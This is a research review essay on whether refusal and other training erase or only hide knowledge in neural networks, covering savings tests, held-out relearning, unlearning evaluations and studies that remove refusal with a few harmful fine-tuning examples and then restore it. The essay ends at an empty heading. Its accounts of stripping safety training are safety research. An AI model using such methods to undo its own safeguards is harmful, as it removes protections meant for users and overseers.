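New training can make a feature harder to use without erasing it. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) treat each feature as an arrow in the space of activations. Training can shrink the arrow, which they call fading, or turn it toward other arrows so that the features overlap. It can also move the feature to a new direction where it remains perfectly readable, while later layers keep reading the old direction.

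They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature i by its allocated capacity:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

where φ_i is the feature's arrow and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. For two features at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has a capacity of 1. If the second turns to (0.6, 0.8), the first one's capacity drops to 1/1.36, or about 0.74. If the first then shrinks to (0.5, 0), its capacity drops again, to about 0.41. Later layers can adapt to a feature that has merely moved, but they can't restore lost capacity.

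In the simplified model, features that a new task never activates receive no gradient, so they don't change unless weight decay shrinks them. Features that the new task activates but doesn't need are forgotten most. When two tasks shared all their features, average forgetting was 0.36 if the old features were irrelevant to the new task, 0.33 if they had the opposite meaning and 0.21 if they had the same meaning.

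Masip and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each and tracked its features with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activations of several versions of a network into a common set of features. When they rebuilt the original readout from the features' new directions, accuracy recovered on the first task but only marginally on the others, so they concluded that most of the features had faded. They used no weight decay, so the new tasks' gradients must have caused the fading.

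This result is the least favorable to the idea that features outlast behavior, but it is weak evidence. The researchers call it preliminary, and a crosscoder only approximates a network's features. A readout rebuilt this way is also less flexible than a probe trained on labeled images, which could amplify a faint feature unless other features drowned it out.

### Drift under reinforcement learning

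Many developers train refusal partly by reinforcement learning, which seems to move features less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal. They also measured how well each model preserved the original's pattern of similarities among Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

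They explain this by where the training examples come from. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own replies and shifts toward those that earn a reward, so it tends toward a way of solving the task that is close to what it already does. Supervised examples may come from anywhere. In support of this, training a model only on its own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning, while adding wrong answers from another model to supervised training did not help. Training on examples written by a reinforcement-learned model also caused as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself had.

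The best predictor of forgetting was the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_before × ln(p_before / p_after)

In a toy task with images of digits, KL divergence accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whereas the size of the change in activations accounted for about half (0.52 to 0.55). A large change in activations is therefore only a rough sign of forgetting. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for less of the variation (R² = 0.71).

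*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple classifier to argue that supervised training causes more forgetting because it also fits the style of its examples. This agrees with the finding that tasks with very short answers did the most damage to refusal in wordy models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two methods' effects on a model's internal circuits. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that supervised training and distillation on a model's own outputs caused nearly identical drift, measured on the states that models reach while generating text. Yet models retained 83% of earlier performance after supervised training and 95% after distillation, so the amount of drift can't fully explain the forgetting.

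Refusal may not benefit from reinforcement learning's small steps in the same way. Suppose a base model refuses 1% of harmful requests and the trained model refuses 99%. Counting only whether each reply is a refusal, the divergence between them is already about 4.5, whatever the training method. If supervised examples have first raised refusals to 85%, the divergence for the remaining step to 99% is only about 0.3. A developer who uses reinforcement learning as a finishing stage would then see little drift from it, because the larger change came earlier. If reinforcement learning does preserve features better, it also preserves those that support harmful compliance.

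### Short and long refusal training

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, so applying their results to refusal is extrapolation. The clearest results also come from small models given supervised training on narrowed data.

Refusal training resembles deleting the rules in that it narrows a model's replies to harmful requests from a mix of answers and refusals to refusals alone. But harmful requests, unlike the deleted rules, stay in the training data, so the model keeps using its features for recognizing them. The knowledge needed to write a detailed harmful answer may hardly be active when a model declines in its first sentence. That knowledge would then face little direct pressure to change, only noise, weight decay and interference from whatever else the model is learning. The disposition to comply is more exposed to change because refusal training directly contradicts it.

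How long that knowledge lasts would depend on the length of training and the learning rate. A pass through 10,000 safety examples in batches of 64 takes about 160 steps, and the bilingual model began to lose French after about 100. The researchers tested the squared rule only in the grammar, but if it also applied to the bilingual model, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would delay the loss to about 10,000 steps. On those assumptions, a short run of refusal training at a low learning rate would leave the features for harmful answers nearly intact, but a run of tens of thousands of steps might not.

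The work on returning facts suggests that refusal training could hide harmful compliance without bringing it back. Refusals tend to open in similar ways, so a single shared direction can produce the right response to almost any harmful request. Like the hint in a product's type, that direction stays useful throughout training, so there would be no pressure to remove it. This fits the finding that removing one direction from Llama Instruct's activations nearly eliminated its refusals, though that result doesn't show how the direction arose.

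The bilingual experiment is a closer match for the separate question of whether refusal survives a customer's fine-tuning. Harmless customer data usually contains neither harmful requests nor refusals, just as the English text contained no French. If refusal behaves like French did, it would disappear from the outputs first, and retraining at that point would restore it almost at once. After longer fine-tuning, the model would have to relearn it almost from scratch.

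## Relearning speed as a measure of what was kept

A model that has to relearn French almost from scratch may still have kept some of it. Researchers usually test this by measuring savings, which is how much faster the model relearns French than it first learned it.

Ebbinghaus, who studied memory with lists of nonsense syllables, introduced the measure in 1885:

savings = (first-time steps − relearning steps) / first-time steps

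Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*. Lists that took 30.8 repetitions to learn took 16.3 to relearn after 20 minutes, a saving of 14.5 repetitions, or 47%. After 31 days, lists that had taken 29.4 repetitions to learn took 28.2 to relearn, a saving of 4%.

Murre and Chessa (2022) prove in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* that if every repetition strengthens a memory by the same amount, savings equal the fraction of the memory that remains. Suppose a list takes L repetitions to learn and a fraction f of the memory survives. Relearning the missing 1 − f takes L(1 − f) repetitions, which saves a fraction f of the original L. Ebbinghaus's data fit the assumption well.

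Networks often learn at an uneven pace. If a network gets halfway to its target in 10 steps, needs another 90 for the rest and then forgets half of what it learned, relearning takes 90 steps instead of 100. It saves 10% of the steps even though it retained 50% of what it learned. Savings can therefore show that something survived, but they are a poor guide to how much.

Relearning experiments on networks go back at least to 1987, when Hinton and Plaut retrained a network on some of the associations it had forgotten and found that the others improved too (*Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*). Hetherington and Seidenberg applied Ebbinghaus's relearning measure to networks in 1989. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* reports that other researchers trying to reduce forgetting also adopted it.

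### What else makes relearning fast

A network may relearn something quickly just because it has become better at learning similar tasks. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained a vision network on ten yes-or-no questions about pictures of shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They added the questions one at a time and kept practicing the old ones. The old questions needed less and less retraining to get back to 95% accuracy, but from the third question on, the network also learned each new question faster than the one before. People also get better at learning with practice. Murre and Chessa note that Ebbinghaus spent a long time learning and relearning lists before he began his experiment.

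Related knowledge also speeds up learning. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then another. A model that began with German reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than a model that began with French. The German model had no earlier training in French, so its advantage couldn't have come from remembering French. A familiar format can also speed up learning, because a model that has already seen the names, answer words and phrasing has less to learn.

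A model that still gets an old fact half right also relearns it faster, because it has less to relearn. Partial knowledge like this is retention, but an ordinary test would already reveal it, and researchers measure savings to find retention that such a test misses.

To rule out skill, format and related knowledge as explanations for fast relearning, researchers need a comparison model that has all three and lacks only the item being tested. If one model starts ahead, they can compare the models at equal starting levels or measure each model's progress from its own starting level.

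### Invented facts

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built these controls into an experiment on single facts. Zhou invented 576 facts, each with eight possible answers, and taught them to Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters). Every fact had three versions of its training history. The table shows shortened examples of the statements for one fact.

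| History | First kind of statement | Second kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

In the control history, the model has seen both "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never the link between them. In the wrong-answer history, it has practiced the same question with a different answer. Across runs, each fact served in every role, so easy facts could not favor one history.

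Zhou then trained all the versions on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. After 100 steps, Zhou made copies and retrained each one on a single target fact, measuring the log-odds of the right answer among the eight candidates, ln(p / (1 − p)). Zhou calculated each copy's gain from its starting level after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 retraining steps, averaged the five gains, and subtracted the control's average from the learned version's.

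On 192 facts reserved for this test, the learned version gained an average of 0.177 nats (units of natural log-odds) more than the control, and the advantage was clear in all three training runs. That multiplies the odds by about 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. The wrong-answer version had no advantage over the control (−0.002 nats), so practice at the question doesn't seem to explain the result. Zhou points out that the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one, which could have hidden a small benefit from practice.

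The model needed 3.7 to 4.0 training steps to give the right answer a probability of 90% when it had never seen the fact. It needed about 0.69 fewer steps, or 18% fewer, when it had once learned the fact. This figure is rougher than the first because Zhou tested the model after two and four steps and interpolated between them, and because the never-seen facts were a separate set. The difference also includes any head start the learned facts had, because steps are counted to a fixed probability.

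The learned facts did have a head start, because the forgetting was only partial. When relearning began, the learned version still favored the right answer by 0.38 to 0.43 nats more than the control did, over twice the savings. Comparing facts at matched starting levels gave somewhat larger savings, of 0.22 to 0.26 nats, so the head start probably doesn't explain them. But this comparison is only reliable where the two versions' starting levels overlap. One of Zhou's attempts to make the model forget more completely reduced the starting gap to 0.09 nats, but it did so by ruining the model's predictions in general. The experiment therefore can't show how large the savings would be for a fact that had disappeared from the outputs altogether.

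Savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, while the gap in the model's answers shrank and then partly recovered. Over that range, how much the model seemed to have forgotten was a poor predictor of how much easier the fact would be to relearn.

### A lost language

The models in *Lost but not erased* forgot much more. Plantinga and colleagues wanted to simulate international adoptees, who can lose their first language entirely and still relearn its sounds faster than other people. Their models had 109 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 hours of speech in each language. In the main example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 steps and then on French alone.

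After 4,000 steps of training on French, the German speech model predicted the next piece of a German transcript with 25.9% accuracy. Randomly shuffling the encoded audio gave 25.4%, so the encoded speech was contributing almost nothing to the predictions. But this test connected the model's current encoder, the part that processes sound, to the decoder from the original German model. An encoder that still represented German well but in a rearranged form would also fail. The result therefore shows that the original decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but not how much German the encoder still held.

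When Plantinga and colleagues trained the model on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that knew only French. They also trained a control on English and then French, which gave it the general benefits of having first learned a language similar to German. The German-trained model still needed 12.8% fewer steps than this control. By these figures, learning English first saved less than 2% of the steps, so nearly all the advantage came from German itself.

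To find where in the network the advantage came from, the researchers swapped groups of encoder layers between the German-trained model and a French-only model. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process sound at a level below individual phonemes. Using linear probes, they also found that the model's extra information about German phonemes was concentrated in its lower layers. The model probably kept general features for processing German speech but little of the vocabulary built on them. The equivalent in a model trained to refuse would be keeping general knowledge of chemistry but losing the instructions for making a particular compound.

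In experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues, a bilingual transformer relearned French almost as slowly as a model trained only on English learned it. On a graph, a model with savings of 13% or 14% would also appear to relearn almost as slowly, so the two results may be more similar than their descriptions suggest.

### Retraining on some items and testing on others

A savings test retrains the network on the old answers, so it can't separate what the network recovers from what it learns again. The held-out design avoids this problem by retraining the network on some of the old items and testing it on the rest. If the items are independent, the retraining can't teach the answers to the test items, so any improvement beyond guessing must come from something the network had kept.

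Hinton and Plaut used this design on a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They taught it 100 random associations, disturbed these by teaching it five new ones, and then retrained it on 50 of the originals. Early in retraining, the other 50 improved nearly as much. The effect held even when they retrained it on only 10.

Relearning one association can improve another because the network stores every association in the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights and a linear output. The first association has the input (1, 1) and the second has (1, 0). If later training raises both weights by 1, the first output is off by 2 and the second by 1. A small correction for the first association might lower both weights by 0.25. The errors then fall to 1.5 and 0.75, so the second association improves even though only the first was retrained.

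Relearning one association doesn't always help the other. If the later training had moved the weights by 1 and −2, the errors would be −1 and 1. Correcting the first association would raise both weights and make the second error larger. With these two inputs, relearning one association helps the other after about three in four random disturbances of the weights. For a simple network retrained on 50 of 100 random associations, Hinton and Plaut calculated that the other 50 should at first improve 94% as fast as the retrained ones. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) later defined a formal measure of this benefit, the drop in error on the items that were not retrained.

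In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the design to a language model and got a much larger effect. They pretrained the model on statements giving details such as the birthday, university and employer of each of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new ones.

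Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the last stage, and later rose to about 20%. At many points during that stage, the researchers took a copy of the model, trained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy after this retraining stayed close to 100% during the initial drop and was still 96% at the end. The retrained copies had to get the whole answer right, whereas the original accuracy measure checked only the first token.

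Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They explain it as a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the original question training, and later steps moved them in quite different directions. It seems that one shared change hid nearly all the old facts, so undoing it for half of them undid it for the rest. The new questions had the same form as the old ones, so the model can't simply have forgotten how to answer questions. The shared change could have been a shift toward the new people's answers, like the one Palit and colleagues found.

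The recovery was thorough but not especially quick. Half of the old questions amounted to roughly 300,000, equivalent to six details about each of 50,000 people. The experiment shows that the facts were still in the weights, but not how little training would have been enough to recover them.

### Facts that developers tried to remove

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used the held-out design because they thought relearning time lacked a reliable baseline. If a model recovers a fact after 50 steps, it is unclear whether 50 is few enough to mean that the fact was only hidden. They tested three unlearning methods of the time, mainly on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others that the unlearning had also targeted.

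The researchers then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test questions by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, this recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact. The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70%, the ratio would be 88%. But guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, so the unlearned model would have kept 45 of the 55 points above chance, or 82%. Most of the information survived even with that correction.

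The result was different for the birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model scored near 100%, those two methods left little or nothing that the test could detect. The first version of this dataset listed some names more than once with different birthdays, and the facts had seemed recoverable. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a LessWrong post about the work, explains the error and cautions against testing unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning.

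In another experiment, Deeb and Roger hid facts that they knew were still in the model. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, at least when they are all hidden in a similar way. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not recover the others, so a failure to recover facts doesn't prove they were erased.

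The post likens the unlearning methods of the time to refusal training, arguing that both hide information without removing it. But the experiments tested only unlearning, so the comparison assumes, rather than shows, that refusal training hides information.

### Small savings and large recoveries

Savings of 14% or 18% can't be compared directly with a recovery of 96%, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Someone who has forgotten a phone number will relearn it within seconds if a friend tells them it, but so would someone who never knew it, so there is little time to save. If the person who forgot the number instead recalls it while practicing other numbers, they must have kept it.

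In the same way, Zhou's model could learn a new fact in about four steps, so having learned it before could save only a few steps. In a held-out test, a model that never learned the facts can't pick them up from the retraining, so even a weak memory can make a large difference to the score.

The models had also learned the old material to different degrees. Pretraining lasted 80,000 steps in the biography experiment, but Zhou taught each set of facts in 500 to 750 steps. The savings studies also used strict controls. Comparing against random weights instead would have produced much larger savings, as it would have in the bilingual experiment.

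Low savings don't prove that the old behavior was erased. As with the lowest-level rules of the artificial grammar, it may have been easy to learn or heavily suppressed.

### Designing a test for refusal training

The right test for refusal training depends on whether the model might have kept a body of facts or a disposition. The held-out design works for facts because they can be independent of one another. Complying with harmful requests is more like following a single rule, and so is refusing them. A model trained to answer half of a set of harmful requests will probably answer the other half too, whether it is recovering an old disposition or learning a new one. Wang, Hu and colleagues' models even learned to comply with harmful requests from training on harmless ones. Recovery on new requests is therefore weak evidence that a disposition survived, unless the test includes a control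 model that was never trained to have it.

Researchers could adapt Zhou's histories to test whether the knowledge behind harmful compliance survives refusal training. They would teach one model invented recipes, and a control model the same names and ingredients without the links between them. They would then train both models to refuse every question about the recipes, retrain both to answer half of the questions, and test them on the other half. If the first model answered correctly much more often than the control, it must have kept the knowledge.

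Testing the disposition is harder. The two models should have the same knowledge, but only one should have a history of answering such requests before the refusal training. The researchers would then count the training steps each model needs to start complying. Ordinary base models pick up compliance in pretraining, so creating the model without that history would require control over the pretraining data. The starting point should be measured by the log-odds of complying rather than by attack success rate, because two models could both answer 0% of harmful requests while one was much closer to answering. A third model, trained to give irrelevant replies to the same requests, would correspond to Zhou's wrong-answer history. The models should also be taught an unrelated new behavior, like the threes in the 1989 work, to check whether one simply learns everything faster.

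The other case, whether refusal survives a customer's fine-tuning, is easier to set up. Researchers could give two copies of a base model the same instruction training, but include refusals in the data for only one. They would fine-tune both on the same customer data until the copy trained to refuse stopped refusing, then train both on the same refusals and test them on new harmful requests. If the copy without earlier refusal training needed 40 steps to refuse 90% of those requests and the copy with it needed 10, savings would be 75%. If the copy with earlier refusal training needed 36 steps, savings would be only 10%, and most of what that training had added would probably be gone.

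Both copies would also need testing on harmless requests, since a model can reach 90% quickly by learning to refuse everything. A stricter test would retrain both copies to refuse one category, such as weapons, and check whether refusals of fraud returned more readily in the copy that had once refused both. The researchers should repeat the test after different amounts of customer fine-tuning, because the bilingual model lost most of its advantage in French between 100 and 1,000 steps. If even the control learned to refuse in three or four steps, they would have to lower the learning rate so that learning took enough steps to measure a difference.

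## Removing and restoring refusal with a few examples

Few studies of refusal measure savings against a control model. More often, researchers remove refusal with a little training, restore it with a little more, and draw conclusions from how little data each step needed.

### Ten examples each way

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on about ten examples could drastically weaken its refusals, and their result became a standard illustration of how fragile safety training is. Zheng and colleagues reproduced it with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The model initially refused every harmful request in their test set, but it refused none of those requests after they trained it on ten examples.

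They then reversed the change by training the compliant model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals from the original model. The refusal rate rose from 0% to about 99%. The researchers find it implausible that ten examples could cancel safety training on more than 100,000, and conclude that the model had never really forgotten that training.

The contrast between ten examples and 100,000 is less striking than it looks, because safety examples mostly repeat one lesson, which is to decline requests of a certain kind. The last 90,000 may therefore add little to the first few thousand.

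In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusal with a single example. The table gives attack success on 330 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The example was a question about getting past security checks, followed by a short refusal. An algorithm picked it from 256 candidates. The algorithm favored examples that would bring the model's replies to harmful requests back toward the original model's without changing its other replies. Restoring refusal this way therefore used more information than the one example contains.

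The single refusal example had little effect on the rest of what the model learned in fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed the 100 harmful examples into a dataset for writing database queries, one refusal example cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 96.7% to 0.0%, while the model's score on writing queries fell only from 97.3 to 97.1.

Guo and colleagues instead removed refusal with harmless data. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, training on ten refusals brought attack success back to zero, and after 5,000 instructions, fifty refusals were enough. The longer fine-tuning had also damaged the models in other ways. In the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, the MMLU score had fallen from 66.5% to 30.6%, where guessing gives 25%, and the fifty refusals raised it only to 32.7%. Either refusal had survived much better than the abilities MMLU measures, or refusing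 is so simple that even a badly damaged model can learn it from fifty examples.

### The argument works in both directions

People often cite removal results as evidence that refusal training only suppresses harmful compliance. They argue that ten examples are too few to teach a model to comply, so it must have been able to comply all along. By the same reasoning, if ten examples can restore refusal, it must have survived the attack. Anyone who accepts either argument because so few examples were needed has to accept the other.

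If both inferences are right, the model has dispositions both to refuse and to comply, and a little training selects between them. Harmful fine-tuning would then be as shallow as refusal training. If both are wrong, because a few examples can teach either behavior from scratch, then the small number of examples needed measures how easy the behaviors are to learn and is weak evidence of what the model kept.

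Removing and restoring refusal do differ with respect to knowledge, because ten examples can teach a model a complete stock refusal but not the facts in a detailed harmful answer. Still, removing refusal with a few examples is no better evidence about the model's disposition to comply than restoring it with a few examples is about its disposition to refuse.

Because a few examples can remove or restore refusal, whoever trains the model last can determine whether it refuses. A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models can restore refusal before anyone uses them, but someone who has downloaded the weights can remove refusal again.

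### How much is new learning?

In the experiment by Zhang, He and colleagues, all three repaired models refused more harmful requests than they had before the attack, which retention alone can't explain. Mistral answered 78 of the 330 harmful requests before the attack and 54 after the repair, so it must have learned to refuse at least 24 requests that it used to answer. The differences for Qwen and Llama are only seven and five requests, but the repaired models also answered harmful requests at lower rates than the originals in a dozen comparisons using different fine-tuning data. The algorithm that chose the example was designed to match the original model, so the extra refusals weren't intended.

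Those 24 requests are a minimum. The single refusal reduced the number of requests Mistral answered by 271, from 325 to 54, and the other 247 refusals could be recovered, newly learned or a mix of both. New learning can contribute a great deal when the original model was not very safe, as with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model.

A control that was never trained to refuse could help show whether Llama 2 had kept some of its refusal training or learned to refuse again from the ten examples. The control would be a base model with instruction training but no refusals in its data. Suppose it answers 95% of harmful requests before training on the same ten refusals. If it answers only 5% afterward, the recovery in Llama 2 is no evidence that refusal survived. If it still answers 80%, most of the recovery must have come from something Llama 2 had kept.

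None of these studies ran that control. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, because they started with base models. They trained two sizes of LLaMA and one Falcon model on 20,000 ordinary instructions, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The average harmfulness of its replies began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000.

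Restoring refusal took ten examples in a model that once refused, while teaching it took several hundred in a model that never had, but the training was too different for the counts to be comparable. Zheng and colleagues trained only on refusals and went through them ten times. Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples with other training data. With 100 safety examples among 20,000 others, a batch of 128 contains fewer than one on average, and the rest of the batch trains the model to follow instructions. They also used older models and scored harmfulness instead of counting refusals.

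Two of their other results suggest what a proper control should measure. A model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Training on refusals of questions also protected the model less well against the same kinds of request phrased as instructions. A model that had kept its old judgment about what to refuse should avoid both problems more easily than one learning from scratch. In *Safety at One Shot*, scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed after the repair, so the repaired model wasn't refusing everything. But those benchmarks contain few harmless requests that sound harmful, so they can't show whether the old judgment came back.

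### Restoring refusal without training

Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without changing any weights, so new learning can't explain the recovery. They started each reply with a fixed refusal opening such as "I'm sorry" and let the model continue. They tested this on two versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost refusal after training on 100 harmless examples. The opening cut attack success from 85.70% to 34.85% in the version with 256 examples of extra refusal training, and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the version with 10,000.

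They argue that the fine-tuning must have disrupted the late-layer routing that turns the model's safety-relevant representations into refusals, and can't have erased the representations themselves, because the opening adds no knowledge of safety. But base models also tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so a model that never had refusal training might respond similarly to the opening.

The difference between the two versions is better evidence. The "I'm sorry" opening eliminated 59% of successful attacks after light refusal training and 96% after heavy refusal training. Both versions came from the same model, never answered a harmful test request before the fine-tuning, and were fine-tuned on the same kind of harmless data, so something from the heavier refusal training must have survived. This may only be a firmer habit of following "I'm sorry" with the rest of a refusal, but that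 habit is part of what refusal training teaches. The comparison has no control without refusal training, since the standard Llama model already refused most harmful requests.

### Springing back toward pretraining

Elasticity offers another explanation for cheap removal. The few examples may not uncover a hidden behavior so much as disturb the model, which then drifts back toward its pretraining data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches every spring, but a stiff spring stretches less. In their analogy, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness:

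F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. The product is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a disturbance that moves the model 0.0001 nats from the pretraining data moves it 1 nat from the safety data.

The theorem behind this formula assumes that the model fits the pretraining data, the safety data and the disturbing data at once. Real models train on them in sequence, which is what made McCloskey and Cohen's network forget. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for each dataset, which the researchers call its main theoretical limitation.

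Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model toward its pretrained state should be easier than moving it away. They saved checkpoints at three points in a fine-tuning run and trained them to imitate one another. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though on safety data the difference was under 6% in seven of nine cases. But the later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier one's state, so ordinary savings (faster relearning of something learned before) could produce the same result without any tendency to return to the pretrained state.

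The other prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model should revert faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* offers the intuition that such a model is pulled back more strongly because it has moved further from its pretrained state. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Gemma on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Their safer start could explain why they deteriorated faster, since they had more safety to lose, but not why they ended up less safe. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

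Guo and colleagues' results only partly fit rebound. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on 100 examples from either of two harmless datasets. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the version with 256 extra refusals ended up less safe than the standard model it came from, which is consistent with rebound. For Llama on Alpaca, attack success was 85.7%, compared with 75.4% for the standard model. But the version with 10,000 extra refusals was safer than the 256-refusal version in all four combinations, with attack success of 59.6% for Llama on Alpaca. Under rebound, it should have been the least safe.

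Elasticity also explains the removal of refusal better than its restoration. If pretraining data influences a model so much more than safety data does, training on ten refusals shouldn't be enough to bring the model back to 99%.

### Why stock refusals come and go easily

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a formula that covers both directions. In its simplest version, each reply is a single token, and the scores the model assigns to different tokens don't affect one another during training. If S is the probability that the model refuses, one training step changes it by about

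ΔS = η S(1 − S) × [ Σpᵢrᵢ − Σpᵢcᵢ − S Σrᵢ² + (1 − S) Σcᵢ² ]

Here η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the share of reply i in the training data, rᵢ is its share among the model's refusals, and cᵢ is its share among the model's compliant answers. The terms containing p, the "driving force", raise S when the training data resembles the model's refusals more than its compliant answers. The remaining terms, the "rebound force", depend only on the model. A sum of squares such as Σrᵢ² measures how repetitive the replies are. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often.

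Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time, and its compliant answers are spread evenly over 100 forms, so that Σcᵢ² is 0.01. Suppose also that it trains on data that resembles neither its refusals nor those answers, so the driving force is zero. With a single stock refusal, the bracket is −0.9 + 0.001, or about −0.9. With ten equally common refusals, it is −0.09 + 0.001, or about −0.09, so the single stock refusal disappears about ten times as fast.

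The single stock refusal also comes back faster than the ten. Suppose S has fallen to 0.1 and the model now trains on its own old refusals, so that p equals r. The bracket becomes 0.9 × (Σrᵢ² + Σcᵢ²), which is about 0.91 for the single refusal and 0.10 for the ten. On this account, refusal is easy both to remove and to restore because refusals are so alike. The calculation assumes that the attack left the relative frequencies of the refusals unchanged, so it applies only if a little of the old training survives.

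The rebound here is away from whichever behavior currently dominates, not specifically toward pretraining, so a model that nearly always complies should also be unstable. The researchers found that models trained to give harmful advice returned to normal within a few steps of training on good advice, but that training would push them that way even without a rebound.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of repetitiveness by training Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to replies in ten different styles. Models trained on more repetitive refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. This also happened when the later training used ordinary instructions. The sets of refusals differed in content as well as variety. Huang and colleagues present their experiments only as consistent with the theory, because they can't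 measure the two forces directly in a large model.

### A trace of earlier refusal training

Another of their experiments comes closer to the missing control. They gave base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 basic instruction training, then trained them on safe replies to harmful requests for different lengths of time. Next, they trained the models on unsafe replies until their safety scores fell back to what they were before the safe training, and then repeated the safe training. The longer a model had trained on safe replies the first time, the faster it relearned them, even though its safety score showed no remaining benefit from the first round when the second began.

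They also measured the probability of the safe replies at the point where the safety scores matched. In one run with Gemma 2, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 for the model never trained on the safe replies, −1.15 after 128 steps of earlier safe training, and −1.04 after 1,024 steps. The largest gap, about 0.34, means that each token of a safe reply was on average 1.4 times as likely as in the first model. Two other runs gave nearly the same figures. Elasticity alone doesn't predict this difference, because a model that had simply returned to its earlier state would have lost it.

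So refusal training can leave a trace that the refusal rate doesn't reveal, though it is less clear what the trace consists of. Both rounds of training used the same safe replies, all written by the language model Qwen3, so the models may have kept some of Qwen3's wording along with, or instead of, a disposition to refuse. A comparison model trained for equally long on Qwen3's replies to harmless requests would help distinguish these possibilities. The experiment also used 8,192 examples per stage, so it doesn't show how training on ten refusals would affect a model that had never been trained on one.

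### Five rounds

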